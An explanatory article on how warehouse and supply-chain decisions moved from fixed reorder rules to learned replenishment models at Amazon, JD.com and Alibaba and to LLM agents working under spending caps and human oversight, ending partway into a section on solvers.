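# From fixed rules to autonomous decisions in warehouses and logistics: what generative AI changes

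## What separates a fixed rule from an autonomous decision?

Logistics is the work of storing goods and moving them to the people who want them, and much of it has run on software for decades. A warehouse may hold tens of thousands of products, too many for a planner to check every morning whether each one needs reordering. Planners therefore write rules for when to reorder, and a program applies them. This is rule-based automation, in which software carries out an action whenever a condition that people wrote in advance is met.

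An autonomous decision is an action that a system chooses from several options and carries out without a person approving that particular action. Since about 2023, vendors and researchers have tied the idea closely to generative AI, which refers to models trained on large amounts of existing material to produce new text, images or code. They often treat the move from automation to autonomy as a single change, though it involves several. Some very old rules run without human supervision, while much of the generative AI in logistics only gives advice.

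### One carton and the software that moves it

When a carton of coffee filters travels from a factory to a customer's kitchen, the company's planning system, usually called enterprise resource planning (ERP), holds the purchase order, the agreed price and later the invoice. In *Towards Autonomous Supply Chains*, Xu, Mak and colleagues (2024) count ERP among the established forms of supply chain automation, along with material requirements planning, which works out what a factory needs to make its products, and robotic process automation, which takes over routine, error-prone office tasks.

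Once the filters are ready to leave the factory, staff use a transport management system (TMS) to choose a carrier, book the load and track the truck. At the warehouse door, a worker scans the pallet, and from then on the warehouse management system (WMS), the software that records where stock is and issues tasks, tracks the carton's location. The WMS assigns the pallet a slot in reserve storage. When the shelf that pickers use runs low, it issues a replenishment task to bring cartons down, and when a customer's order arrives from the planning system, it issues a picking task. After packing, the TMS selects a parcel carrier. At the carrier's hub, a conveyor sorts the parcel by zip code. FedEx's blog post *Agentic AI* uses such a conveyor as its example of traditional automation and adds that a person has to step in when the barcode is unreadable.

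Nearly every handover on this route can follow a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. The most important of these rules governs buying.

### When to order, and how much

The reorder point is the stock level at which a rule triggers a new order. Suppose customers buy 40 cartons a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the supplier takes 5 days to deliver. Average sales over those 5 days are 200 cartons, so a planner who reordered at exactly 200 would run out before about half of deliveries and therefore needs extra stock, called safety stock.

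How large a cushion depends on how much five days of sales can vary. If each day's sales are independent of the others, their variances add up: five days at 100 each make 500, and the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √5, or about 22. If total sales also follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, they stay within 1.645 standard deviations above the average 95% of the time. With a 95% service target, then:

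safety stock = 1.645 × 10 × √5 ≈ 37

reorder point = 40 × 5 + 37 = 237

The target is only the chance of getting through one wait for delivery without running out of stock. Stock still runs out in roughly one wait in twenty, and the target doesn't measure how many customers that affects.

The number 237 determines when to order. The quantity is a separate choice, and many companies use a fixed lot, say 240 cartons, or six days of sales. To avoid repeating the order every morning until the truck arrives, the program compares 237 with the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus unfilled customer orders.

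Other companies let a formula set the quantity each time. Under an order-up-to policy, also called base-stock, the program orders whatever brings the inventory position back to a target. If it runs once a day, today's order has to last until tomorrow's order can arrive, which is six days away, so the target covers six days instead of five:

target = 40 × 6 + 1.645 × 10 × √6 ≈ 280

order = target − (on hand + on order − backlog)

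With 90 cartons on hand, 160 on order and no backlog, the program orders 30, and anyone can check the calculation by hand. A third common design, the (s, S) policy, combines the two ideas. It orders nothing until the position falls to s, then orders enough to raise it to S. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and generative AI, notes that these policies came out of mathematical inventory theory long before modern machine learning, and says they made the trade-off between service and risk transparent.

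Transparent rules can still produce bad results when they interact. *Assured autonomy* points out that in supply chains generally, locally sensible actions can make the whole chain unstable when there is delay and uncertainty. The best-known example is the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow from the shop back to the factory. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024), drawing on Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), attributes this effect to the failure of companies along the chain to agree on order quantities.

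A small calculation shows one way it arises. Suppose a shop uses the order-up-to policy above, but re-estimates average demand each day from the last five days of sales. Sales have been a steady 40 cartons a day, and one day they are 50. The five-day average rises to 42, and the target, which covers six days, rises by 12. The shop therefore orders the 50 it sold plus another 12, or 62. A wholesaler using the same method receives this order, raises its own average and target, and orders about 88. The distributor that supplies the wholesaler then orders about 146. Ten extra cartons sold in the shop have led the distributor to order more than a hundred extra. A few days later the busy day drops out of the shop's average, the target falls back, and the shop's order dips to 28. These swings occur even though no one made a mistake and every program did what its planner specified.

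### An email that fits no field

Suppose stock falls to 237, the program orders the usual 240 cartons, and two days later the supplier writes that the next shipment will be half the usual size.

The reorder rule uses only stock on hand, stock on order, the backlog and a threshold, so it can't take an email into account. Until somebody reads the email and corrects the order, the program keeps counting 240 cartons as on their way. The true position reaches 237 on day 3, and an order placed then would arrive on day 8, with 37 cartons still on the shelf. Instead, the program doesn't record the shortfall until day 5, when a worker scans in 120 cartons. It orders at once, but that order arrives on day 10, when the shelf has been empty for about a day at average sales.

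An agreed electronic format for shipping notices can fix this particular case, because the supplier's new quantity can then go straight into the planning system. But the format only handles facts that someone has already designed a field for, and suppliers also write that a port is congested, or that they can send the blue packaging now and the white in March.

Researchers met the same limit when they tried to build more flexible software. From the 1990s they proposed programs, called agents, that would negotiate and coordinate on behalf of companies in a supply chain. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* that most of these agents relied on handwritten decision rules, structured data and fixed communication protocols, and often struggled with unforeseen situations and unstructured information. Few companies adopted them. Jannelli and colleagues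 give cost and scarce skills as one reason. Another was that every partner had to accept the same message templates, so adopting the software meant reorganising several companies at once.

A large language model (LLM) removes part of this obstacle. It is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, including reasoning and commands to other software. Given the supplier's email and the order record, it can produce "quantity: 120" in whatever format the planning system requires. But an LLM by itself only produces text, so something has to connect that text to the systems that buy and ship.

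That something is usually an agent in the newer sense of the word, which has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI's is about results, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's is about control, with LLMs directing their own processes and use of tools. Older computer science has a broader definition that includes "reactive" agents, which consist only of condition-action rules, and by that standard the reorder rule is an agent too. The narrower meaning is more useful for logistics. In this sense, an agent is an LLM run in a loop, where it reads the situation, calls software tools, sees the result and continues towards a goal. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a stock lookup or an order form.

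### Three questions inside one phrase

Much writing on the subject treats the move from fixed rules to autonomous decisions as one step. Georgia Tech's *The Age of Autonomous Supply Chains is Here* (2025) announces a move from automated systems to "truly autonomous operations". It is a news item about experiments with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. Microsoft's *Towards Autonomous and Reliable Supply Chains*, the page of a research project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes the project's aim as the change "from rule-based automation to true autonomy". FedEx divides the field into traditional automation, generative AI and agentic AI, in that order.

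These phrases raise at least three separate questions. The first is whether a person gives sign-off, meaning approval of a single proposed action before it takes effect, or the action goes ahead without it. The second is where the policy, the link from each situation to an action, came from. People may have written it, as with the number 237, or a program may have learned it from data or from trial and error. The third is whether the model is generative, so that it composes text or code, or whether it returns a number or picks from a fixed list.

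The answers are almost independent of one another. Every combination exists or is easy to build except a generative model that isn't learned, since today's are all learned. Four examples show the range.

| System | Who approves each action? | Written or learned? | Generative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder rule that sends orders to the supplier by itself | Nobody | Written | No |
| Forecasting model trained on past sales that sets and places orders by itself | Nobody | Learned | No |
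| LLM assistant that summarises shipment data for a manager | The manager, who takes any action personally | Learned | Yes |
| LLM agent that reads the supplier's email and orders the missing cartons | Nobody, within a spending cap | Learned | Yes |

The reorder rule in the top row does not fit the usual story. When connected to the supplier's order system, it can run for years without sign-off, which makes it as unsupervised as anything in the table. But it does not make autonomous decisions as defined above, because it can do only one thing at 237, and the person who set the threshold made that choice.

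The line between a fixed rule and an autonomous decision is not always sharp. Many companies plan delivery routes with a solver, a program that computes the best plan for a problem stated mathematically. People write the goal and the constraints, such as the fewest miles with every parcel delivered by six, and the solver selects one plan out of millions. No planner chose that plan or could have listed the alternatives. If trucks follow it without human sign-off, it is fair to call the plan an autonomous decision, even though the system hasn't learned anything.

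FedEx's three categories look different when these questions are considered separately. The conveyor sorts parcels without approval, whereas the generative tool drafts a summary that a manager uses to decide what to do, so the older technology acts more independently of human approval. In FedEx's account, people also play much the same role in traditional and agentic systems, handling exceptions that the software cannot resolve. Its example of an agentic system uses shipment data to answer customers who ask where their order is. An ordinary lookup does the same job for a customer who types in a tracking number.

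According to Georgia Tech, the agents in the experiments learn and adapt. Yet people set all four of the researchers' conditions for success: a capable model, guardrails (hard limits, enforced outside the model, on what an agent may do), well-chosen data and refined prompts. An LLM has learned, mostly from text, but many agents do not keep learning from the warehouse where they work.

### Scales of automation

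Engineers defined levels for dividing work between people and machines long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person and a computer should share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Some undersea jobs are the same every time and suit fixed automation, but many vary, and the computers of the day could not handle the varied jobs alone.

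Their answer included a scale of ten levels that researchers still cite. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person gives sign-off. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without any human involvement.

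The scale measures only approval, so a high level is not a sign of sophistication. Of the four examples, a reorder rule that sends its orders and emails the planner a list afterwards sits at level 7, while an LLM assistant that can discuss port strikes and currency risk sits at level 4 at most.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed part of this in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and grading each stage separately by how automated it is. On this scale, the LLM assistant scores high on analysis and near zero on carrying anything out. The reorder rule gathers stock figures and sends orders automatically, with hardly any analysis in between.

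More recent scales describe the person's role instead of the machine's stages. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales from the undersea work through the levels of driving automation for cars. It adopts the version in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names five roles for the user. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when a risky step needs permission, and an observer just monitors.

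Their main claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, which need not rise with its ability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do sums has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background. The reorder rule in logistics also shows that very simple software can be autonomous. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish autonomy from authority, which is the set of decisions an agent may make. Autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. The distinction matters once money is involved. An agent with permission to spend €10,000 that asks the planner about every purchase has a lot of authority but little autonomy.

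Xu and colleagues define an autonomous supply chain as one that governs itself, with key entities, typically companies or groups of companies, capable of "making and enforcing their decisions with little or no human intervention". Their definition combines intelligence, the ability to work out what to do in a changing and uncertain situation, with automation, the ability to carry it out. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. On their seven-level scale, from 0 (fully manual) to 6 (fully autonomous), the supply chain first makes its own decisions at level 4. At that level, it might restock ahead of an expected surge in demand but still need a person to pick the supplier.

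Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstration falls well short of their demanding definition. They simulated an imaginary meat wholesaler in Cambridge. After a user submitted an order for 50 kg each of three meats, software agents selected suppliers, arranged delivery and monitored the journey without further help. The agents made all these choices by following simple predefined rules, including one that took price into account when selecting suppliers. The researchers call these functions more "automated" than "intelligent". Without that explanation, someone watching the agents exchange messages on the screen could easily have thought they were more sophisticated.

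None of these scales measures how much is at stake. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021) supplements them by sorting supply chain automation by the process it handles. The lowest level covers single tasks, such as data entry or one negotiation. The next covers coordinating stock and production schedules, and the highest covers forming whole supply chains at short notice. The software can be equally sophisticated at every level, but the decisions become broader, and that should weigh heavily in any choice about who approves them.

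### In the loop and on the loop

Company policies and laws often use two terms for human oversight. Human-in-the-loop means a person must approve each action before the system takes it. Human-on-the-loop means the system acts within set limits while people monitor it and can step in.

Suppose an agent reads the supplier's email on day 2, finds the order and works out that 120 cartons are missing. With a human in the loop, the agent prepares a second order and puts it in a queue for the planner to approve. If the planner approves it by day 3, the cartons arrive in time. If the planner is on holiday, the shelf runs empty, just as it did under the old rule. With a human on the loop, the order goes out immediately, provided it is within the spending cap, and the planner can still cancel it if the supplier allows. But if the agent has misread the email and the supplier meant a different shipment,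 the company may own 120 cartons it did not need before anyone checks the order.

Companies can vary the level of autonomy by order value, for example by sending orders under €5,000 automatically and holding larger ones for a planner's approval. The planner is then "on the loop" for small orders, monitoring them and able to step in, and "in the loop" for large ones. This resembles the approver role in the scale by Feng and colleagues. The €5,000 limit is itself a fixed rule, because a person sets it in advance.

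## Which logistics decisions did learned systems already take before language models?

Learned models help with several logistics jobs, including routing warehouse robots, but the best-documented case from before LLM agents is buying. Well-paid vendor managers used to do this work at Amazon. A vendor manager for Tide detergent, for example, worked out how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price and placed the orders. By the late 2010s, software did much of this, often without human approval.

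### Amazon's withdrawal of human buyers

TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by Alex Kantrowitz, dates the change to 2012, when senior managers began to ask whether people needed to do these tasks. Staff called the effort Project Yoda. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, ran a team that varied from a few dozen scientists to more than 100. Textbook forecasting methods worked for products that sold in volume but failed for those that sold only occasionally. Herbrich recalled that the methods suited perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, and Amazon had 20 million. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of Amazon's human buyers.

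The software moved from advice to action in stages. At first, vendor managers saw its predictions in their ordering tools and decided for themselves what to order. In 2015 Amazon renamed the programme Hands off the Wheel, and senior managers soon set targets for the share of retail tasks that should run with no human action. Changing an order by hand remained possible but became harder. *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (Los Angeles Times, 2018), a Bloomberg story drawing on current and former employees, reports that a manager could at first easily raise an order when a brand announced a marketing campaign that the algorithm had not predicted, but that anyone who overrode the software later had to justify it. TheWrap adds that some changes needed approval from a category manager. By then, the software's order went ahead by default unless a person got permission to change it.

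The programme also automated some negotiation with suppliers. From about 2016, suppliers who wanted to join Amazon's short "lightning deal" sales entered their offer in an online portal instead of calling a vendor manager, and software decided whether to accept it and how many units to buy. Amazon says the purpose was to move people to new products, not to eliminate jobs. Many vendor managers did move to other roles at the company, though the Los Angeles Times also reported a rare round of layoffs in 2018.

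### From a forecast to an order quantity

In most automated ordering, a model forecasts demand and a formula turns the forecast into an order. Researchers call this predict-then-optimise. The reorder rule for coffee filters is a simple version in which the forecast is an average and a standard deviation.

An accurate forecast does not guarantee a good order. A forecast that is 10 cartons too low is as accurate as one that is 10 too high, but the first may lose 10 sales while the second only takes up some shelf space. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on ordering at the Chinese retailer JD.com, cites several studies in which small forecasting errors grew in the second step.

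A learned replenishment model combines the two steps. It takes in data about a product and outputs the quantity to order. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn higher rewards. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon did this.

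Their starting point is the state, which is all the information the model receives when it has to choose. For each product, this includes stock on hand, orders on the way, earlier orders, past demand, page views, the time to the next public holiday, price and cost. The action is a single number, the quantity to order that week. The reward is the week's cash flow:

reward = price × units sold − unit cost × units ordered

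Suppose a carton of coffee filters costs $6 and sells for $10. An order of 240 cartons costs $1,440 at once and earns nothing until the cartons arrive and sell, so a model that maximised only this week's reward would never order anything. Training therefore maximises the total reward over many weeks, with later weeks counting slightly less. Sales can't exceed the stock on the shelf, so ordering too little can lose sales. Nobody has to specify a safety stock, because training increases the orders if extra cartons bring in more through avoided lost sales than they cost.

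The policy that chooses an action based on the state is a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Amazon used one network for all products and scaled its output by each product's recent demand, because one product may sell ten units a week and another ten thousand.

### Training on replayed history

An untrained model would make expensive mistakes if it learned by placing real orders, so Madeka and colleagues trained theirs on historical data. They assume that a retailer's order for coffee filters does not affect customer demand, competitors' prices or the supplier's delivery time. If so, the historical record of these remains valid when the order changes. A simulator can then go through two years of recorded demand week by week, replace the real orders with the model's, and calculate the resulting stock and cash.

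One part of the record needs repair first. When a product sells out, the sales figure shows how much was on the shelf, which may be less than customers wanted. Amazon estimates the missing demand from page views. Suppose 600 people look at the coffee filters while they are in stock and 30 buy a carton, a rate of 5%. The filters then sell out, and another 200 people visit the page:

corrected demand = 30 + 5% × 200 = 40

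Without this correction, a model could learn to order too little for exactly the products that kept running out.

The simulator consists of simple arithmetic, so a computer can work out how the total reward would change if each number in the network were slightly higher or lower. Training shifts every number in the direction that increases the reward, replays the history and repeats. Madeka and colleagues call this method DirectBackprop. More general reinforcement learning methods don't use the simulator's equations this way, so they have to estimate the direction from the results of many trials.

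Replay also comes with a mathematical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average result in the replay differs from the true expected result, for every policy under consideration, by no more than

R × T × √( ln(2N/δ) / 2A )

Here R is the range between the best and worst possible weekly reward, T is the number of weeks, N is the number of candidate policies and A is the number of products. Quadrupling the number of products halves the bound, which favours a retailer with a huge catalogue. But the proof assumes that products are independent, and a lockdown or a holiday affects thousands of them at once. When part of the demand has to be estimated, as with the page views, the estimation error adds to the bound.

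### Tests against existing software

Madeka and colleagues trained their model on two years of data from a sample of 80,000 products and tested it on 19 later weeks. They measured performance against an upper limit, set by a program with perfect knowledge of future demand, prices and delivery times. The standard comparison was a newsvendor formula, which sets a stock target by weighing the cost of ordering too much against the profit lost by ordering too little. Starting from the same stock, the formula earned 65% of the upper limit and the learned model earned 79%. A version of the formula that handled delivery times better earned 74%, closing almost two thirds of the gap without reinforcement learning.

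The researchers then ran a 26-week live trial, randomly dividing 10,000 products into two groups. The learned model set the order quantities for one group, and Amazon's existing newsvendor system set them for the other. The model's group held about 12% less stock, give or take 6 points, with no statistically detectable difference in revenue. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the model beat the system it was meant to replace. The trial did not compare the model with human buyers, because software set the quantities in both groups.

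In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a network to choose inventory orders at JD.com. For each past situation, they calculated the order that would have been best in hindsight, given what customers went on to buy and when the delivery arrived. The network learned to reproduce that order from the information available beforehand. In a field experiment, the model substantially reduced holding, stockout and total inventory costs compared with JD.com's existing practice.

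Madeka and colleagues object that orders computed in hindsight leave out uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that demand is equally likely to be 30 or 50 cartons, and that a lost sale costs $3 while a leftover carton costs $1. In hindsight, the best order is always 30 or 50. A network trained to minimise its squared error against those answers would order 40, at an expected cost of $20, whereas ordering 50 has an expected cost of only $10. A training penalty that treats shortages as worse than leftovers can correct this, but someone has to choose that penalty.

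JD.com has since tested a successor. An operations research model tries out possible orders in a simulation of the business and produces reference orders. Zhao and colleagues train a neural network on these orders, then improve it with reinforcement learning. In September 2025 they compared it with JD.com's existing algorithm, so this test, like Amazon's, was between two programs. It covered 331 products in three snack categories, or 3,899 combinations of product and warehouse. Holding costs were about 30% lower, stock sat in the warehouse for 5.27 fewer days, and the in-stock rate rose by 2.29%. These gains are large, but they come from one month and a small part of the catalogue.

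### Alibaba's comparison with human buyers

Alibaba's buyers had long received recommendations from algorithms, which they were free to ignore. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AI vs. Human Buyers*, compared human buyers with a new system in which the algorithm's order was final. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes the study's first test, in April 2020 at the Shanghai operation of Freshippo, Alibaba's supermarket chain, and a longer comparison at Tmall, Alibaba's online store, from August 2020 to November 2021.

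Liu and colleagues found that the algorithms ran out of stock less often than the buyers while holding less inventory. During COVID-19 lockdowns, buyers placed larger orders, yet their products sold out more often. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, explains that deliveries slow down when every retailer is ordering more. In Xin's hypothetical example, an order twice the normal size takes 30% longer to arrive, and the supplier ships 20% less than ordered.

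For the coffee filters, this would mean that a panicked buyer who orders 480 cartons instead of 240 receives 384 after six and a half days instead of five. Customers want 60 cartons in that extra day and a half, but the safety stock is only 37, so the shelf is empty before the truck arrives. The delivery then brings far too many cartons.

The researchers' second algorithm, unlike their first, treated the supplier as another player who responds to large orders. It therefore dropped the assumption behind simple replay that the retailer's orders leave the rest of the world unchanged. The researchers estimated that for goods with sales of $10 million a day, the first algorithm could add $19 million a year to profit and the second $31 million.

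It is hard to judge how much of the difference came from the algorithms, because Chicago Booth doesn't explain how the comparison divided products between software and buyers. By the end of the study, algorithms were replenishing more than half of Tmall's products, including all the slow-moving ones. People still handled the fast sellers and products with frequent promotions and price changes, which require coordination with marketing. Xin gives toilet brushes as an example of a slow seller and toilet paper as an example of a fast one. If the comparison divided products in a similar way, buyers would have had more stockouts in a lockdown regardless of what they ordered, because shoppers hoard products like toilet paper.

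Previously, one buyer could manage thousands of products, many of which rarely sold. For the buyers who remained, the number of products per buyer fell by 70%.

### The order-up-to formula returns

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that Alibaba's early system needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain the models. Much of the catalogue therefore stayed on predict-then-optimise software, which engineers could maintain with help from one or two scientists.

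The replacement uses a single network for every product, made possible by a formula much older than machine learning. The network now outputs the target for an order-up-to policy instead of outputting the order quantity directly. The policy works like the one for coffee filters, but its target depends on 190 inputs, including promotions, seasons and supplier data. If a coming promotion raised the coffee-filter target from 280 to 330, the order would rise from 30 cartons to 80. A second constraint makes the network build the target from four demand figures (recent and longer-term sales, near and more distant forecasts) plus a constant. The network chooses only the weights, so higher demand normally leads to a larger order.

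Amazon's researchers deliberately avoided this formula in 2022 because earlier theory had shown that order-up-to policies are not optimal when delivery times vary and customers who find a product out of stock buy elsewhere. Xie and colleagues reply that their network can learn to cancel out the formula where it does harm. The formula gives the network a sensible starting point, which prevents blunders such as a large order for a product that is already overstocked.

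Their tests on past data support this, within limits. Without the two constraints, Alibaba's preferred training method left products out of stock on 10 percentage points more days and held stock for 6 days longer. Each version had only 10 training runs, at about a day per run, and more tuning might have narrowed the gap. The kind of method Amazon uses depended much less on the constraints. Without them, it had about 2 percentage points more stockout days than Alibaba's best version and held slightly less stock.

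Researchers at other retailers have also brought older theory back into training. Maggiar, Andaz and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, penalise a learned policy during training when it breaks rules that the best policies are known to follow. JD.com's researchers wanted, in part, to find out why an order went wrong. The 2023 model trained its sales forecast and its orders together but did not use the forecast to set the orders. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) describes a version that sets orders using the forecast, so staff who see an odd stock level can check whether a bad forecast caused it.

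Alibaba's live results come from three comparisons, none of them randomised. In July 2024 the company tried the model on 10% of its imported products, chosen because their stock levels were poor. Compared with the other 90%, these products' stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their average time in stock fell by 9.53 days. Products chosen when they are doing badly tend to improve anyway, so these figures probably overstate the model's effect.

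The April 2025 rollout gives a more believable estimate. It covered all imported products and 87% of domestic ones, which left too few products for a direct comparison, so Xie and colleagues simulated what the old software would have ordered under that month's actual delivery times. The new model kept imported goods in stock for one day less and domestic goods for two days less, with no clear change in stockouts. Alibaba says this reduced stock by 350 million yuan (roughly $50 million) and capital costs by 13.3 million yuan a year (roughly $1.8 million), with the dollar figures converted by Columbia Business School. In July and August 2025, imported goods spent 20% less time in stock than a year earlier, but many other things could also have changed.

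By October 2025 the model was managing replenishment for all of the more than 100,000 products that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, across about 20 main warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse. These included the fast sellers that people still handled in 2021. In the April comparison, the best-selling domestic products showed the largest reduction, about four days, again compared with older software. Xie and colleagues don't say how far buyers can still change an order.

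### What the models miss

None of these systems can take in a supplier's email. They can use words only after somebody has converted the text into a fixed set of numbers, as Amazon did with its product descriptions. Errors in the data can also make even an easy prediction wrong. Herbrich was baffled when Amazon's software could not forecast sales of white socks. According to TheWrap, a review found 58,000 colour categories in the company's data, many of them created by misspellings and non-standard names. A human buyer would have recognised most of the misspellings, but the team had to standardise the colours before the software's forecasts recovered.

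Buyers also hear things that never enter a database, such as the marketing campaign that Amazon's managers could once allow for. Xin makes the same point about inside information that suppliers share in conversation. A company that removes the buyer may lose this information.

The other weakness is dependence on past conditions. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier models that go straight from data to orders fit old patterns and short-term noise too closely, which makes them unreliable for unusual demand and for products that seldom sell. Results also depend on the simulator. Amazon's assumed that suppliers always ship the full order, and Madeka and colleagues warn that such differences from reality could make the measured improvements meaningless. A policy that always buys too much looks wasteful in their simulator but might do better in reality, where its spare stock would cover short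 shipments.

*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) later addressed this with a generative model that produces possible sequences of deliveries, predicting each shipment from the ones before it, much as an LLM predicts the next piece of text. These sequences make the practice environment more realistic, while a separate policy places the orders.

Alibaba accepted a cruder simulation, in which each product's delivery time is fixed. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave too little stock when real delivery times vary widely, but in their experience the easier training more than makes up for it. They aim to retrain the model about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. This keeps it up to date, but a model trained on July to September, for instance, has no examples of the huge Chinese shopping festival on 11 November. The model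 receives upcoming promotions as an input, but Alibaba chose July and August for its year-on-year comparison because those months have no major ones. At JD.com, Zhao and colleagues deal with promotions by letting experts guide the final stage of training, so people can influence these orders without approving each one.

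## How does a language-model agent plan and carry out a logistics decision?

Unlike the learned ordering models, an LLM agent can read a supplier's email and act on it. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the model acts by writing a tool call, which names a program and its input values. Ordinary software then runs the program and can return the result to the model as text.

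That surrounding software also holds the passwords, so the model never accesses the WMS or TMS directly. The company can therefore check or refuse any call before it takes effect.

### The agent loop

An event such as an email, a sensor reading or a scheduled check starts the process. The model receives its standing instructions, the event and a list of the tools it may call. It requests records, reads them and decides what to look up next. Once it has enough information, it compares the options and issues a command. It then rereads the affected records to check that the command worked, and writes a log entry.

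A programmer who automates the same job in the traditional way must decide in advance which records to fetch and when. As *ContractBench* (2026) describes, an agent sees the outcome of each step before it chooses the next. It can therefore follow up on something unexpected, but it can also choose a wrong step partway through, and some actions cannot be undone.

### A late truck, step by step

Suppose a café chain has ordered 150 cartons of coffee filters and will collect them on Thursday at 4 p.m. The warehouse is counting on a delivery of 240 cartons on Wednesday afternoon. At 9:10 on Wednesday morning, the carrier emails that the truck has broken down and won't arrive until Friday. The TMS still shows a Wednesday arrival because nobody has updated it.

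The company has told its agent to get customer orders out on time at the lowest total cost. The agent may book transport for up to $300 without sign-off. It makes these calls:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Look up the truck's load in the TMS | 240 cartons of coffee filters, due Wednesday at 3 p.m. |
| Find the orders that need them in the planning system | 150 cartons for the café chain, collection Thursday at 4 p.m. |
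| Check unreserved stock in the WMS | 90 cartons, so the order is 60 short |
| Search the café chain's contract | A charge of $5 for each late carton |
| Check stock at the company's second warehouse | 130 cartons, of which 45 should sell before the next delivery there |
| Request transport quotes through the TMS | Van from the second warehouse, arriving Thursday at 11 a.m.: $280. Van to the broken-down truck, arriving Wednesday evening: $620. Extra delivery to the café chain on Friday: $140 |

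The second warehouse can spare 130 − 45 = 85 cartons, which is more than enough. That leaves three options:

send 90 cartons on time and 60 on Friday = $140 + 60 × $5 = $440

move 60 cartons from the second warehouse = $280

collect 60 cartons from the broken-down truck = $620

The agent chooses the second warehouse and issues a command to book the van. A program outside the model checks the $280 against the $300 limit and allows the booking. The agent then reads the records and finds the van in the TMS and a picking task for 60 cartons in the second warehouse's WMS. It reserves the 90 cartons already in stock so that no other customer can buy them, corrects the truck's arrival time, and logs the email, the three options and the booking. On Thursday, a worker scans in the 60 cartons. The scan starts the loop again, and the agent confirms that the order is complete.

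If the van had cost $320, the program would have refused the booking, even though the van would still have been the cheapest option by $120. The agent would then have put the case in the planner's queue. The planner might not have long to answer, because freight quotes expire. *ContractBench* tests agents on conditions such as expiry times, which outside systems often attach to the information they return.

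If the planner doesn't answer in time, the agent can still book Friday's extra delivery, since $140 is under the limit. Late charges bring the total to $440. The limit counts only the booking price, so it blocks the cheaper option and allows the more expensive one.

### Agents that follow a written procedure

A planner who had dealt with many late trucks could have written down most of these steps in advance. Warehouses have many written instructions like these, called standard operating procedures. *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Amazon uses to carry out these procedures on live warehouse systems.

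One of the agent's jobs is to diagnose faults on robotic conveyors, where a single slow station can hold up the whole building within minutes. When a reading looks wrong, the agent queries the dashboards, works through a 63-step decision graph to find the cause, and issues an alert or a maintenance ticket. It writes short programs to compare readings with thresholds, because models make arithmetic errors when they do sums in prose. It keeps a memory of earlier investigations so it doesn't report the same fault twice. At one warehouse, the agent has processed about 8,000 events and issued 3,435 alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets.

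The agent also reads tickets in which staff ask, in their own words, for someone to deal with expired, damaged or recalled stock. Amazon's network processes tens of thousands of these tickets a day. An existing scanning process handles about 80%, and the rest take a person about six minutes each. The agent interprets the request, checks which stock qualifies and submits the pick, typically in about three minutes. A worker then inspects the items.

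Liu and colleagues estimate from expert reviews of a sample that the agent handles 94.4% of its tickets correctly. That is a good rate, but if 20,000 tickets arrived in a day, 4,000 would go to the agent, and it would get more than 200 wrong.

When the Amazon researchers gave one agent the whole procedure graph, it tended to confuse branches and skip steps. They then showed it only the relevant part of the graph, with full instructions for one step at a time, and gave separate checks to helper agents. This produced a fully correct set of actions in about 15% more of the conveyor scenarios. In live use on the conveyors, the remaining errors came from gaps in the written procedure and from bad data.

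This agent acts without human approval, but it makes fewer choices than the agent in the late-truck example because people wrote the branches and the model works out which one applies. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026) combines the two approaches for planners who want to ask questions about their company's data. Its agents follow fixed workflows for known tasks and can explore freely for the rest. They performed about as well as a single agent that always explored freely, while using roughly a quarter of the tokens, the small units of text by which providers usually charge.

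### Leaving the optimising to a solver

Agents can also hand the hardest part of a decision to a solver. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's OptiGuide, which places an LLM between a planner and a solver.

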